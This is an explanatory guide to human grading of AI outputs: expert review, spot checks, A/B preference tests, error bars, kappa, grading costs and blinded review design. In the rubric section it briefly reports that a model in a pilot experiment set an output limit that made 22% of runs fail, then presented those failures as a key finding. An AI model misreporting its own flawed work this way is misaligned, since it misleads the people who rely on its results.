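# Human grading in AI evaluation: when to use expert review, spot checks and A/B preference tests

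## What human grading is and what each form of it measures

In human grading, people assess an AI system's output. Developers, their customers and government testing bodies use it alongside automated grading, in which a program checks each output against a fixed rule or a second AI model scores it. Software grades most of the output because people are slow and expensive. RAND, an American policy research organisation, names the cost and speed of expert graders as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale.

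Counting the teams that use human grading gives a different picture from counting the outputs that people grade. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step work. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% reported human checking, 52% a model as grader and 42% fixed rules (respondents could pick several). The sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own networks. The human checking category also includes engineers approving an agent's proposed action before it runs, which is closer to supervision than to grading. Even so, most of these teams did not rely on software alone.

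### Evaluations, tasks, transcripts and graders

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The assistant has to confirm who the customer is, look up the refund policy, issue the refund in the payments system and explain what happens next. An evaluation tests whether it does so. Someone gives the assistant an input and applies a grading rule to the output.

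Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) defines the parts of an evaluation. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Here the inputs are the kettle message and the customer's record, and the criterion is the correct refund. A transcript is the record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. A grader is anything that scores some aspect of the attempt, and one task can have several graders. An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim. For example, a customer support suite might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations to staff.

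The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things after the attempt. The assistant may end by saying "your refund is on its way" when the payments system shows no refund. A grader who reads only the assistant's messages would pass that attempt.

Anthropic's example of a refund task uses several graders. Programs check that the ticket is closed, that the refund exists and stays within a limit of 100, that the assistant verified the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model judges whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and kept to the policy it had looked up. All of these graders run without a person, but a person has to check whether the model judges empathy the way a customer would.

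### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds. Code graders are fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and a team can easily see why one failed an output. They are also brittle. A program that checks for "40.00" will reject a correct answer that gives the amount as "forty euros". Model graders scale well and can handle free-form text and some nuance, but they cost more than code graders and their verdicts can change from run to run. Human graders offer what Anthropic calls "gold standard" quality and match the judgement of expert users, which is why teams need to calibrate model graders against them. They are expensive and slow, and the work often requires more specialists than most teams can find.

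Anthropic advises using code graders where possible, model graders where necessary or where a team needs the flexibility, and human graders "judiciously", for additional validation. Once a model grader has proved reliable, Anthropic considers occasional human review enough. This advice reflects one company's experience, and "judiciously" is vague. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, more specifically recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and continuing periodic human review afterwards. It also warns that deciding to automate can bias evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. For example, it is easier to count refunds completed within ten turns than to judge whether the assistant treated the customer fairly, so a suite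 can gradually stop measuring fairness without anyone having decided to drop it.

The term "gold standard" also needs some care, because human graders interpret the same criterion differently and their standards change as they read. *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, gives the example of a reviewer who checks that an assistant escalates refund cases to staff as the policy requires, and realises only after several conversations that the process itself is maddening for customers. That change makes early and late grades hard to compare. It is also a large part of why human graders are useful, since a fixed checklist would have kept passing those conversations.

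### The question behind each form

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models and found that teams often gathered evaluation data they could not turn into improvements. Part of the trouble was technical, because they could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure. But it helps to know beforehand what decision a human grade is supposed to inform, and the three main forms of human grading inform quite different ones.

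In an expert review, people qualified in an output's subject read it and judge whether it is good enough to use. For the refund assistant, a consumer-law specialist might read its explanations of customers' rights before the shop publishes them as standard replies.

A spot check means examining a sample to judge the whole it came from, in this case to find out whether the team can trust the evaluation suite and its automated grades. For example, a reviewer might pull 100 refund transcripts that a model has already graded and count the wrong grades. Spot checks are easy to confuse with expert review because the same person can do both. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send outputs to experts when the model grader reports low confidence, and also send a random share of the high-confidence ones. Grading the low-confidence outputs is expert review, while grading the random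 share is a spot check on the grader.

A preference test measures which of two versions users prefer. The result is relative, so a new version of the assistant can win comfortably even when both versions misstate the refund policy.

| Form | Who grades | What they grade | Typical volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | People qualified in the subject | Individual outputs | 20 to 50 at a sitting; hundreds in a formal study | A verdict on each output, with reasons |
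| Spot check | A domain expert or someone on the product team | A sample of tasks, outputs or automated grades | 10 to 20 transcripts a week; 100 or more in a full review | An estimate of how far to trust the suite |
| Side-by-side test | Users or recruited raters | Two outputs for the same request | Up to thousands of comparisons | A win rate |
| Live A/B test | Real users, each with one version | Nothing directly; the team records what they do or report | Days or weeks of traffic | A difference in outcomes |

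These volumes are rules of thumb. The smaller ones come from *AI Evals*, which also suggests 100 to 200 human labels to validate a model grader for a single kind of failure. At the larger end, a pilot evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, used seven annotators for 508 conversations (2025), and MT-Bench, a public dataset for testing model graders, contains 2,391 side-by-side comparisons.

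The last two rows of the table are both called "A/B testing". Anthropic's guide uses the term for both, once in its list of human grading methods and again for experiments on live traffic. In a side-by-side test, one person sees two replies to the kettle complaint and says which is better. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people preferred one version, with ties counted by a stated rule. In a live A/B test, the shop randomly assigns each customer to one version of the assistant and then compares the groups, for instance by how many customers had to write in again within a week. Because customers don't compare the versions themselves, the team infers the preference from their behaviour, and a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. A live test measures what happens to actual users, which a side-by-side test cannot, but Anthropic notes that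 it needs enough traffic, covers only deployed changes and gives little information about why the results changed.

NIST's pilot shows how much the choice of grader can affect the result. Testers used three chat applications and filled in questionnaires, while annotators labelled the conversations. NIST converted both into risk scores out of 10, where higher is worse. A trip planner scored 3.06 from the annotators' labels and 1.67 from the testers' answers, and a meal planner scored 3.56 and 2.03. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored higher from the testers' answers (5.00) than from the annotators' labels (3.58). The two groups were answering different questions, so the gaps don't come from disagreement alone. Even so, a team that collected only one score would have formed a different impression of each product depending on which it chose.

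### Random error, systematic error and the confidence interval

Every form of human grading produces a figure from a limited sample. Suppose a reviewer passes 86 of 100 refund transcripts. Given another 100 from the same week, the reviewer might have passed 82 or 90. This variation is random error, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

Sampling uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for pass-or-fail grades. With a pass rate p from n outputs, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, and the interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of p. For 86 passes in 100, the standard error is about 0.035, so the interval runs from 79% to 93%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true rate. With 400 outputs and the same pass rate, the interval would run from 83%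 to 89%, so halving the width requires grading four times as many outputs. The formula is unreliable when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. For example, 20 passes out of 20 give an interval of zero width, even though the true rate could be below 100%.

It also assumes that the outputs are independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages tripled it to 1.34. Ten transcripts about the same faulty kettle likewise carry less information than ten about unrelated complaints. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft guidance on automated evaluation recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors.

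Grading more transcripts does not reduce systematic error. A reviewer who misreads the refund policy and passes refunds on items returned too late will make the same mistake in the next thousand transcripts, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a clear case among 21 model graders that chose between pairs of answers. Two were highly repeatable, with test–retest reliability above 0.95, but favoured an answer for its position on the page. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen each position 50% of the time. The worse of the two, Qwen 3 8B, chose one position about 69% of the time, and rerunning it would not have corrected the bias.

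### Cohen's kappa

Often nobody knows the right grade, so a team cannot measure a reviewer's errors directly. It can instead give the same outputs to two graders and see how often they agree. But two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

Two graders mark the same 100 refund transcripts, with these illustrative results:

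| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 80 | 6 |
| Grader A fails | 6 | 8 |

They agree on 88, so raw agreement is 88%. Each of them passed 86 and failed 14. Had each handed out those grades at random, both would have passed the same transcript with probability 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.7396, and both would have failed it with probability 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7592. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

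κ = (0.88 − 0.7592) / (1 − 0.7592) ≈ 0.50

Kappa is so low because the graders agreed on only 8 of the 20 transcripts that at least one of them failed. If the same 88% agreement had come from 44 shared passes and 44 shared failures, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.76.

Gaps this large between agreement and kappa occur in real data. McHugh's 2012 introduction to kappa cites a comparison of human and automated detection of abnormal blood samples with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555. The 2026 review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* includes a dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48, but chance agreement probably explains only part of that drop. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, and 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70.

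Whether a kappa of 0.50 is acceptable depends on the scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify ultrasound traces, uses two scales, and 0.50 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's but "weak" on McHugh's. McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, but says kappa can understate agreement because it corrects for guessing, which trained graders seldom do. McHugh therefore recommends calculating both kappa and percent agreement.

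Kappa is an estimate from a sample. By McHugh's formula, the confidence interval around the 0.50 in the example runs from about 0.24 to 0.77, so 100 transcripts are too few to show whether these two graders' true kappa is above or below 0.60. A high kappa would not rule out systematic error either, since two reviewers who learned the same wrong reading of the refund policy could agree on every transcript.

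## Deciding which form of human grading a case calls for

Six questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Can a program check the output? If it can, people only have to confirm that the program checks the right thing.
2. Has a model grader agreed with people on this task? If it has, the model can do the grading and people can spot-check it.
3. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it? Expensive or irreversible errors call for expert review before anyone acts on the output.
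4. How many outputs are there? People can read all of 40 a month, but only a sample of 50,000.
5. Does a specialist or the user define success? An analyst knows whether a credit memo is sound, but only customers know whether they like the way an assistant talks to them.
6. Is there enough traffic for an experiment? With thousands of users a week, a team can run a live A/B test. With fewer, it can show people two versions side by side.

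The questions start with the cheapest forms of grading, so a team pays for human time only when software isn't enough. They work better when applied to one quality of an output at a time than to a whole product. For the online shop's refund assistant, a program would check the amounts, a consumer-law specialist would review the statements about customers' rights, and customers would judge the tone.

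### Ruling out the work that software can do

*AI Evals* gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's contacts. To test whether the assistant creates a contact on request, a program queries the database afterwards and checks that exactly one matching record exists. This test needs no human grades, but it does need examples that should pass and examples that should fail for every condition, because a test that nobody has seen fail may pass everything.

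Before a team relies on a model grader, the guide recommends splitting the human-labelled examples of each kind of failure into three sets. The smallest, 10 to 20% of the total, supplies examples for the grader's prompt. The team uses a development set to improve that prompt and keeps a test set untouched until one final check. The development and test sets should each hold 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures where possible. The team then measures how many failures the grader catches and how often it marks a pass as a failure.

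Finding enough failures for the development and test sets can be difficult. Suppose an AI system at a bank drafts 40 credit memos (the documents that support lending decisions) a month, and 5% of them contain a serious defect. That makes two defective memos a month, so collecting 60 to 100 failures would take 30 to 50 months. The bank could plant defects in sound memos to speed this up, but at such a low volume it is simpler to have people read the memos. With a 2% defect rate, a chat assistant that sends 50,000 replies a month produces 1,000 defective ones. *AI Evals* suggests searching for rare failures among retries and unusually long conversations, since a small random batch can miss them.

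A model grader may be premature even when the team has enough examples. Many failures come from preferences the team never wrote into the prompt, such as wanting short answers, and the guide advises fixing those failures first. It recommends model graders only for failures that persist, because each grader needs labels and regular maintenance.

Some qualities may also be hard to grade automatically. In proposing *EnterpriseVal*, a framework for evaluating AI in companies, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) predict that a calibrated model grader will exceed a kappa of 0.6 when checking for unsupported or irrelevant sentences, but not when judging whether a draft covers what an expert would expect. They have not tested this. If they are right, a bank could automate much of its fact-checking but would still need analysts to check memos for omissions.

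### What a judgement costs

The price of human grading depends on who the graders are and how long they take. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, recruits professionals to train and grade AI models, and its advertised rates give a rough idea of the market. In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Mercor's website gave an average of $86 an hour. By September the company put the average at about $105, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* (2026). General tasks, such as reviewing AI search results, paid about $50, while a psychiatrist could earn up to $350 for writing clinical scenarios and grading the answers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists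 and up to $120 for software engineers.

Rates for similar work vary widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compared roles open to US residents over the four weeks to 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median advertised rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These are offers, not earnings, and the category mixes several professions, but a team that budgets from a single listing could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

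The price of an expert judgement depends on hourly pay and how long the judgement takes. Mercor's job posting *Business Domain Expert* gives both. It offers $60 to $80 an hour to people with at least five years' experience in administration, marketing, human resources or accounting. Each expert ranks five model outputs for the same task, scores them from 0 to 100 and writes a rationale that cites specific passages. Mercor allows about two hours for this, which works out at $24 to $32 per output.

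However, each expert first solves the task unaided, which takes three to ten hours, and then spends about an hour on feedback. Counting all that time raises the price to between $72 and $208 per output. Someone who has just done the task probably knows better where an answer is likely to go wrong, but a team has to decide whether that knowledge is worth paying at least three times as much.

The closest match for spot checks is Mercor's *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert* role, which offered $50 to $175 an hour for grading model outputs against a written list of criteria. The table combines these rates with assumed times for spot checks and side-by-side comparisons.

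| Form | Hourly pay | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, reading and scoring only | $60–$80 | 24 minutes | $24–$32 |
| Expert review, including solving the task and feedback | $60–$80 | 72–156 minutes | $72–$208 |
| Spot check against written criteria | $50–$175 | 5 minutes (assumed) | $4–$15 |
| Side-by-side comparison by a recruited rater | $50 | 1–2 minutes (assumed) | $0.80–$1.70 |
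| Live A/B test | None | None | No price per judgement |

These figures cover only pay. Platform fees, training and any second opinion are extra. Ali and colleagues would have at least two people grade each output and a third settle disagreements, which at least doubles the cost. A live A/B test needs no paid graders, but it takes engineering time, and some customers get the worse version while it runs.

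### The break-even rule for reviewing everything

A simple calculation shows whether it is worth reviewing every output. Let d be the share of outputs with a defect, and L the average loss when a defective output gets through. Without review, the expected loss per output is d × L. A reviewer who catches a share c of the defects reduces it to d × (1 − c) × L, but each review costs R. Reviewing everything pays when

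d × L > d × (1 − c) × L + R

which simplifies to

d × c × L > R

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. L is smaller when a mistake can be reversed. If the shop can correct a wrong refund the next day, the loss is the cost of the correction and some annoyance, whereas a bank cannot easily withdraw a loan that it granted on a faulty memo.

Ali and colleagues include the same trade-off in a larger model of what an AI system is worth to a company. Reviewers' time counts as a cost, and the number of errors that remain depends on the share reviewers catch. A manager who proposes shorter reviews therefore has to include both the hours saved and the defects that hurried reviewers will miss.

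The defect rate has to be per output. EnterpriseVal measures hallucination as the share of sentences without support in the permitted sources, but a small share of sentences can affect a large share of documents. If 2% of sentences are unsupported and the errors fall independently, about 64% of 50-sentence memos contain at least one. Not all of those errors would cause a loss, so a team should count only the outputs with a defect that would.

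The catch rate is harder to know. A team can measure it by planting known defects and counting how many the reviewers find, but few teams do, and Ali and colleagues call the catch rate the least-studied quantity in the literature. They guess that reviewers catch fewer than 70% of defects in fluent drafts with citations, and that the share falls as the drafts improve. If so, review becomes less valuable as models improve, because there are fewer defects and reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

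### Credit memos, chat replies and a change of tone

All the figures in these cases are illustrative. Suppose that each defective credit memo costs the bank $20,000 on average, that a reviewer catches 70% of defects and that a review costs $150, which buys about 86 minutes at Mercor's average of $105 an hour. One review then prevents

0.05 × 0.70 × $20,000 = $700

of loss for $150, so the bank should review every memo. Over a month, 40 reviews cost $6,000 and prevent $28,000 of losses. The expected loss falls from $40,000 to $12,000, because reviewers still miss 30% of the defects.

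The inputs are guesses, so it helps to work out how wrong each could be without changing the decision. If the other inputs stay fixed, review still pays for itself with a catch rate as low as 15%, an average loss of only about $4,300 or a defect rate of about 1.1%. The bank can therefore be quite unsure how many defects its reviewers catch and still reach the same decision. If the system improves until fewer than one memo in a hundred is defective, the bank should redo the calculation.

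For the chat assistant, suppose that 2% of replies are defective, that a reviewer would catch 70% of them and that each costs the shop $3. A review would prevent

0.02 × 0.70 × $3 = $0.042

or about 4 cents of loss. One minute of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour costs 83 cents, roughly twenty times as much. Checking all 50,000 replies in a month would cost about $41,700 to prevent $2,100 of losses, so the shop should read a sample. The answer would change if errors became expensive. At one minute per review, checking everything would pay once the average loss exceeded about $60, which is plausible for replies about gas appliances or prescription drugs.

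A change of tone, such as making the shop's assistant sound less formal, doesn't fit the rule because there is no defect to catch. Anthropic describes a good evaluation task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, but two customer service managers may well disagree about tone. Revising the grading criteria, as Ali and colleagues would do whenever kappa falls below 0.6, is unlikely to help when the disagreement is about taste.

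Customers' preference decides this case, and the shop has enough customers to measure it. The shop can begin with side-by-side comparisons, at a dollar or two each, to rule out a version that most people dislike. A live A/B test can then show whether the new tone affects how often customers complete their request or write in again. If the new tone does badly, the shop can restore the old one within minutes. The programs that check refunds should keep running throughout, since an instruction to sound friendlier might also make the assistant more generous with refunds.

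### What the break-even rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject good outputs. When defects are rare, these mistakes can easily outnumber the defects caught. Take 1,000 outputs with a 1% defect rate, and a reviewer who catches 70% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. The reviewer would correctly reject 7 outputs and wrongly reject about 50. If f is the share of good outputs rejected and W the cost of redoing one, the condition becomes

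d × c × L > R + (1 − d) × f × W

For the credit memos, a 5% false rejection rate and $300 of rework would add about $14 per memo, which is too little to matter. In a product with cheap outputs and few defects, false rejections could cost more than the defects.

Delay matters too. A credit memo can wait a day for a reviewer, but a customer in a chat window expects an answer in seconds. Even a free review might make the assistant worse if customers gave up before it was finished.

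A legal duty to review overrides the calculation. As Ali and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, although a 2026 amendment deferred the obligations for standalone systems to December 2027. Oversight does not necessarily mean reading every output, but where a law or contract requires a person to approve each one, the calculation can only show what compliance costs.

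The rule also uses an average loss, which can hide rare but very large losses. An average of $20,000 could mean that every defective memo costs about that much, or that one in a hundred costs $2 million and the rest nothing. A small lender that could not survive a $2 million loss should review its memos even when the average is below break-even.

### When a spot check is worth its cost

A spot check of chat replies is worth doing when it corrects a score the team is about to act on. Under the break-even rule, catching defects alone doesn't seem to justify the check, because a reviewer who reads 200 replies would cost $167 and catch about three defects, saving around $8.

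Suppose the shop is considering a cheaper model that matches the current one on its evaluation suite. If the score is misleading, the switch will cost $100,000 in bad refunds before anyone notices. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that grading errors are hiding a real decline, and a 70% chance that reading 100 transcripts would expose them. The check is therefore worth 0.10 × 0.70 × $100,000, or $7,000. Reading the transcripts costs about $875, at five minutes each and $105 an hour. These figures are also illustrative, and the calculation applies the break-even rule to a wrong decision instead of a defective output.

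Scores can be very inaccurate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks gave random results that were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model with a less constrained set of tools and instructions, the score rose to 95%. Because Anthropic made both changes together, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from better grading. Still, a team that relied on the first score would have underestimated the model.

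Grading errors can also favour one model over another. Anthropic mentions a benchmark by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in which some tasks told agents to reach a stated score but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions were marked down and did worse than models that ignored the target. The resulting ranking would have misled someone choosing a model, even if the average score looked reasonable.

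A spot check is most useful when a score is close to a decision threshold, because a small grading error could change the decision. It adds little when nobody acts on the score. *AI Evals* calls dashboards built on composite scores "usually performative", and a team with such a dashboard would gain more by dropping it than by checking its numbers.

### When a live A/B test is the wrong choice

A live test exposes customers to a version before anyone knows whether it is better. That is acceptable for a change of tone, where the worst outcome is some irritation, but much harder to defend when the possible harm is severe. If the harm is also rare, the test will probably miss it.

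Suppose the old version of the shop's assistant gives dangerous advice about repairing a kettle in one conversation in 20,000, and the new version does so in one in 10,000. In an A/B test with 10,000 conversations in each group, the expected number of dangerous replies is 0.5 for the old version and 1 for the new. The test would be very unlikely to reveal that the risk had doubled, and a customer could get an electric shock while it ran. An electrician could instead read the assistant's replies to a few dozen questions about faulty appliances before release.

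Low traffic rules out a live test even when the harm is mild. If the bank split its 40 memos a month between two versions of its drafting system, each version would produce 240 memos in a year. Suppose the old version had 12 defective memos and the new one had 6. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so after a year the bank would still not know which version was better. An analyst who compared both versions' drafts for the same loan applications would learn more within a few days.

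Users don't notice some harms. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a guarantee has expired, the customer may say thank you and leave. The shop would record a short conversation, no refund and no further contact, all of which look like success. A live test could then favour whichever version misleads people more convincingly. Asking customers for feedback wouldn't solve this, because people can't report an error they haven't noticed, and Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse and skewed towards severe problems. A consumer-law specialist could spot the error by reading the reply alongside the terms of the guarantee.

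### EnterpriseVal's intensity rule

The break-even rule needs a defect rate, which a company may not have before it has tested a system. Ali and colleagues propose a way to decide how thorough that testing should be. They rate a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of its errors from 1 to 4, then set the evaluation intensity at

E = ⌈(autonomy + consequence) / 2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number.

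At autonomy level A0, a system answers questions. At A1 it drafts documents with citations for people to edit, and at A2 it uses tools for steps such as retrieving records or checking rules. An A3 system carries out several steps with human checkpoints, while an A4 system acts on other systems within set limits and people review its actions afterwards. The consequence tiers run from C1, for internal and reversible errors, through C2, where the output informs someone's judgement, and C3, where it alters records or decisions, to C4, where an error could cause regulatory, customer or financial harm. The formula gives these levels:

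| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | E1 | E1 | E2 | E2 |
| A1 | E1 | E2 | E2 | E3 |
| A2 | E2 | E2 | E3 | E3 |
| A3 | E2 | E3 | E3 | E4 |
| A4 | E3 | E3 | E4 | E4 |

Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds its own:

- E1 requires graders to check at least 100 units for accuracy against the sources. A unit is whatever the grader inspects, such as a sentence, a citation or a whole task.
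- E2 adds a measure of agreement between graders, confidence intervals and at least two runs of each task. The system must pass on the pessimistic end of the interval. If a company requires 80% and the interval runs from 79% to 93%, the system doesn't yet qualify.
- E3 adds a test of whether the system succeeds on at least four attempts in a row, a limit on the cost per successful task and a log of every step. A system that succeeds 75% of the time passes four independent attempts in a row only about 32% of the time.
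- E4 adds deliberate attempts to make the system fail, validation by an independent team and monitoring after launch.

Credit-memo drafting has an autonomy level of A1 and a consequence level of C3, so it needs an E2 evaluation. The refund assistant is at A4 because it issues payments itself and at C4 because it can cause customers financial harm, so it needs an E4 evaluation. A company that classified systems by autonomy alone might barely test a drafting tool because people edit its work. EnterpriseVal's formula partly prevents this, since it assigns E3 to an A1 system with C4 consequences.

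The paper presents the rule as a proposal and gives no evidence that companies that follow it make better decisions. Its own pilot at a bank did not record the sample sizes and agreement figures that E2 requires. Averaging can also give a lower level to a system whose errors have more severe consequences. An assistant that answers medical questions could be at A0 and C4, which gives E2, while an autonomous system that tidies internal files at A4 and C1 gets E3. The medical assistant would not need adversarial testing or independent validation, even though its errors could injure someone. It would be safer to treat the formula's result as a minimum and raise it wherever the consequences are severe.

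The formula also leaves out volume and does not give the number of outputs people should read once a system is in use. A bank that completes an E2 evaluation can put the resulting estimate of its defect rate into the break-even rule.

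## Running a blinded expert review

An expert review can supply the defect rate that the break-even rule needs, as long as the experts judge the output and not its author. In a blinded review, graders don't know which system or person produced what they are reading. To run one, a team:

1. defines who is qualified to grade
2. recruits graders and tests them
3. writes the grading criteria
4. pilots the criteria on outputs that every grader sees
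5. hides the source of each output and shuffles the order
6. collects written reasons
7. has at least two people grade each output
8. settles the cases on which they disagree

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows most of these steps on a large scale. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable (the finished work) that a professional produced for it. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and had experts compare AI models' deliverables with the professionals'.

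Most teams will run a much smaller review. Suppose the online shop wants to publish 60 standard replies about customers' rights. Its assistant has drafted all 60, its legal staff have answered the same questions, and outside consumer lawyers will grade both sets. All figures for this case are illustrative.

### Finding and testing graders

A reviewer's qualifications should match the task closely. An experienced criminal lawyer may not know how long a customer has to return a faulty kettle, and could pass a reply that gives the wrong deadline. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required the people who wrote the tasks to have at least four years' experience in the specific occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them, and its experts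 averaged 14 years' experience. OpenAI recruited further experts in each occupation as graders, but Patwardhan and colleagues give no separate entry criteria for them.

A CV can't show how carefully someone reads, so without a test the shop may not discover a weak grader until it has paid for hundreds of grades. It could test applicants on ten replies, six with a planted error and four without, and hire those who find at least five errors and reject no more than one sound reply. The sound replies prevent an applicant from getting full marks by rejecting everything.

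The team can also estimate the catch rate by planting a few more errors during the review itself, but it has to leave those errors out of the final results.

### Pass/fail, rubric or ranking

Before writing any criteria, the team has to decide what kind of verdict it wants. A pass/fail grade matches the decision the shop makes about each reply, which is whether to publish it as it is. It produces a defect rate directly and suits outputs that someone will either use or reject. However, it doesn't show how bad a failure is, so a reply with one confusing sentence counts the same as one that denies a customer a legal right. Pass/fail grading also misses any improvement that stops short of the threshold.

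A rubric divides the judgement into separate criteria. It works well when the team wants to know what to fix and the experts can say in advance what a good output contains. Adding up the items can be misleading, however. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet by the group's own standards their work on every task needed revision or deserved rejection. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

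The shop can guard against this by making some criteria compulsory. If the correct deadline is compulsory, a reply with the wrong deadline fails even if it meets the other nine criteria.

Rubrics also miss qualities that experts recognise but can't easily write down. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried a separate rubric for each freelance project. They found that a design could satisfy its rubric and still fall below a professional standard, so they replaced the rubrics with a single overall judgement.

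Ranking an AI output against a professional's avoids having to define "good enough", since the professional's work sets the standard. This suits the question of whether a system could take over work that people do now. But the result depends on how good the professional's work was, and a win rate counts every loss the same, even though a losing output may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

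| Format | Question to the grader | Fits when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Could we use this as it is? | Someone will use or reject each output | Hides how serious a failure is |
| Rubric | Which of these criteria does it meet? | The team needs to know what to fix | A high total can hide a fatal error |
| Ranking against a professional | Which of these is better? | AI might replace existing human work | Gives no absolute standard |

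A team can combine comparison with pass/fail grading for little extra work, because reading the output takes most of the time. An expert who has spent an hour comparing two reports needs only another minute to say whether each is fit to use. For the shop, pass/fail grading with a few compulsory criteria is enough, since it doesn't need to know whose replies are more elegant.

### Writing and piloting the criteria

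A criterion such as "legally accurate" leaves each lawyer to decide how much inaccuracy matters. One might fail a reply for leaving out a rare exception that another thinks no customer needs to know. The score would then depend partly on which lawyer read which reply. The criterion "states the correct deadline for returning faulty goods" leaves much less to their judgment. Graders also need to be told whose point of view to take. Mazeika and colleagues tell their graders to judge as a reasonable client would, which discourages them from failing a logo because they dislike the colour.

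In a pilot, all the graders mark the same small set of outputs independently and then compare their verdicts. Ten replies would be enough for the shop. If a lawyer missed an error, they need more training or a slower pace. If two lawyers read a criterion differently, the team should rewrite it. If they read it the same way but disagree about the law, the shop has to choose a position and write it down. The team should leave the pilot grades out of the final results, because the graders have discussed those replies and the criteria have probably changed.

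Without a pilot, these problems emerge halfway through the review, when you must either regrade everything or accept grades based on two standards. Mazeika and colleagues learned in preliminary evaluations that their rubrics were weak, before they had built the whole benchmark around them. They also used early tests to set time limits.

A pilot can expose bad tasks as well as bad criteria. If a request is ambiguous, two graders may disagree because they interpret it differently. Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and one reviewer had to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete the task with the material supplied. Graders still considered about 8% of the released tasks underspecified.

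### Hiding the source

A lawyer who knows that a machine wrote a reply may look harder for mistakes, or may forgive clumsy wording they wouldn't accept from a colleague. Either habit would distort the comparison with the legal staff's replies. Someone who isn't grading should therefore put all 120 replies into the same template, remove names and file properties, and give each reply a random code. That person should keep the key to the codes until the grades are final.

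The team should shuffle the replies before grading. If the lawyers read all the assistant's replies on Monday and all the staff's on Friday, any change in their mood or standards over the week will look like a difference between the two sources. In a ranking, the team should also randomise which output comes first, so that a grader's preference for one position doesn't consistently favour the same source.

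Mixing in human work also puts the assistant's failure rate in context. If the lawyers reject 7 of the assistant's 60 replies and 6 of the staff's, the assistant is doing about as well as the staff. If they reject 7 of the assistant's and none of the staff's, the shop has a reason to keep its staff writing the replies.

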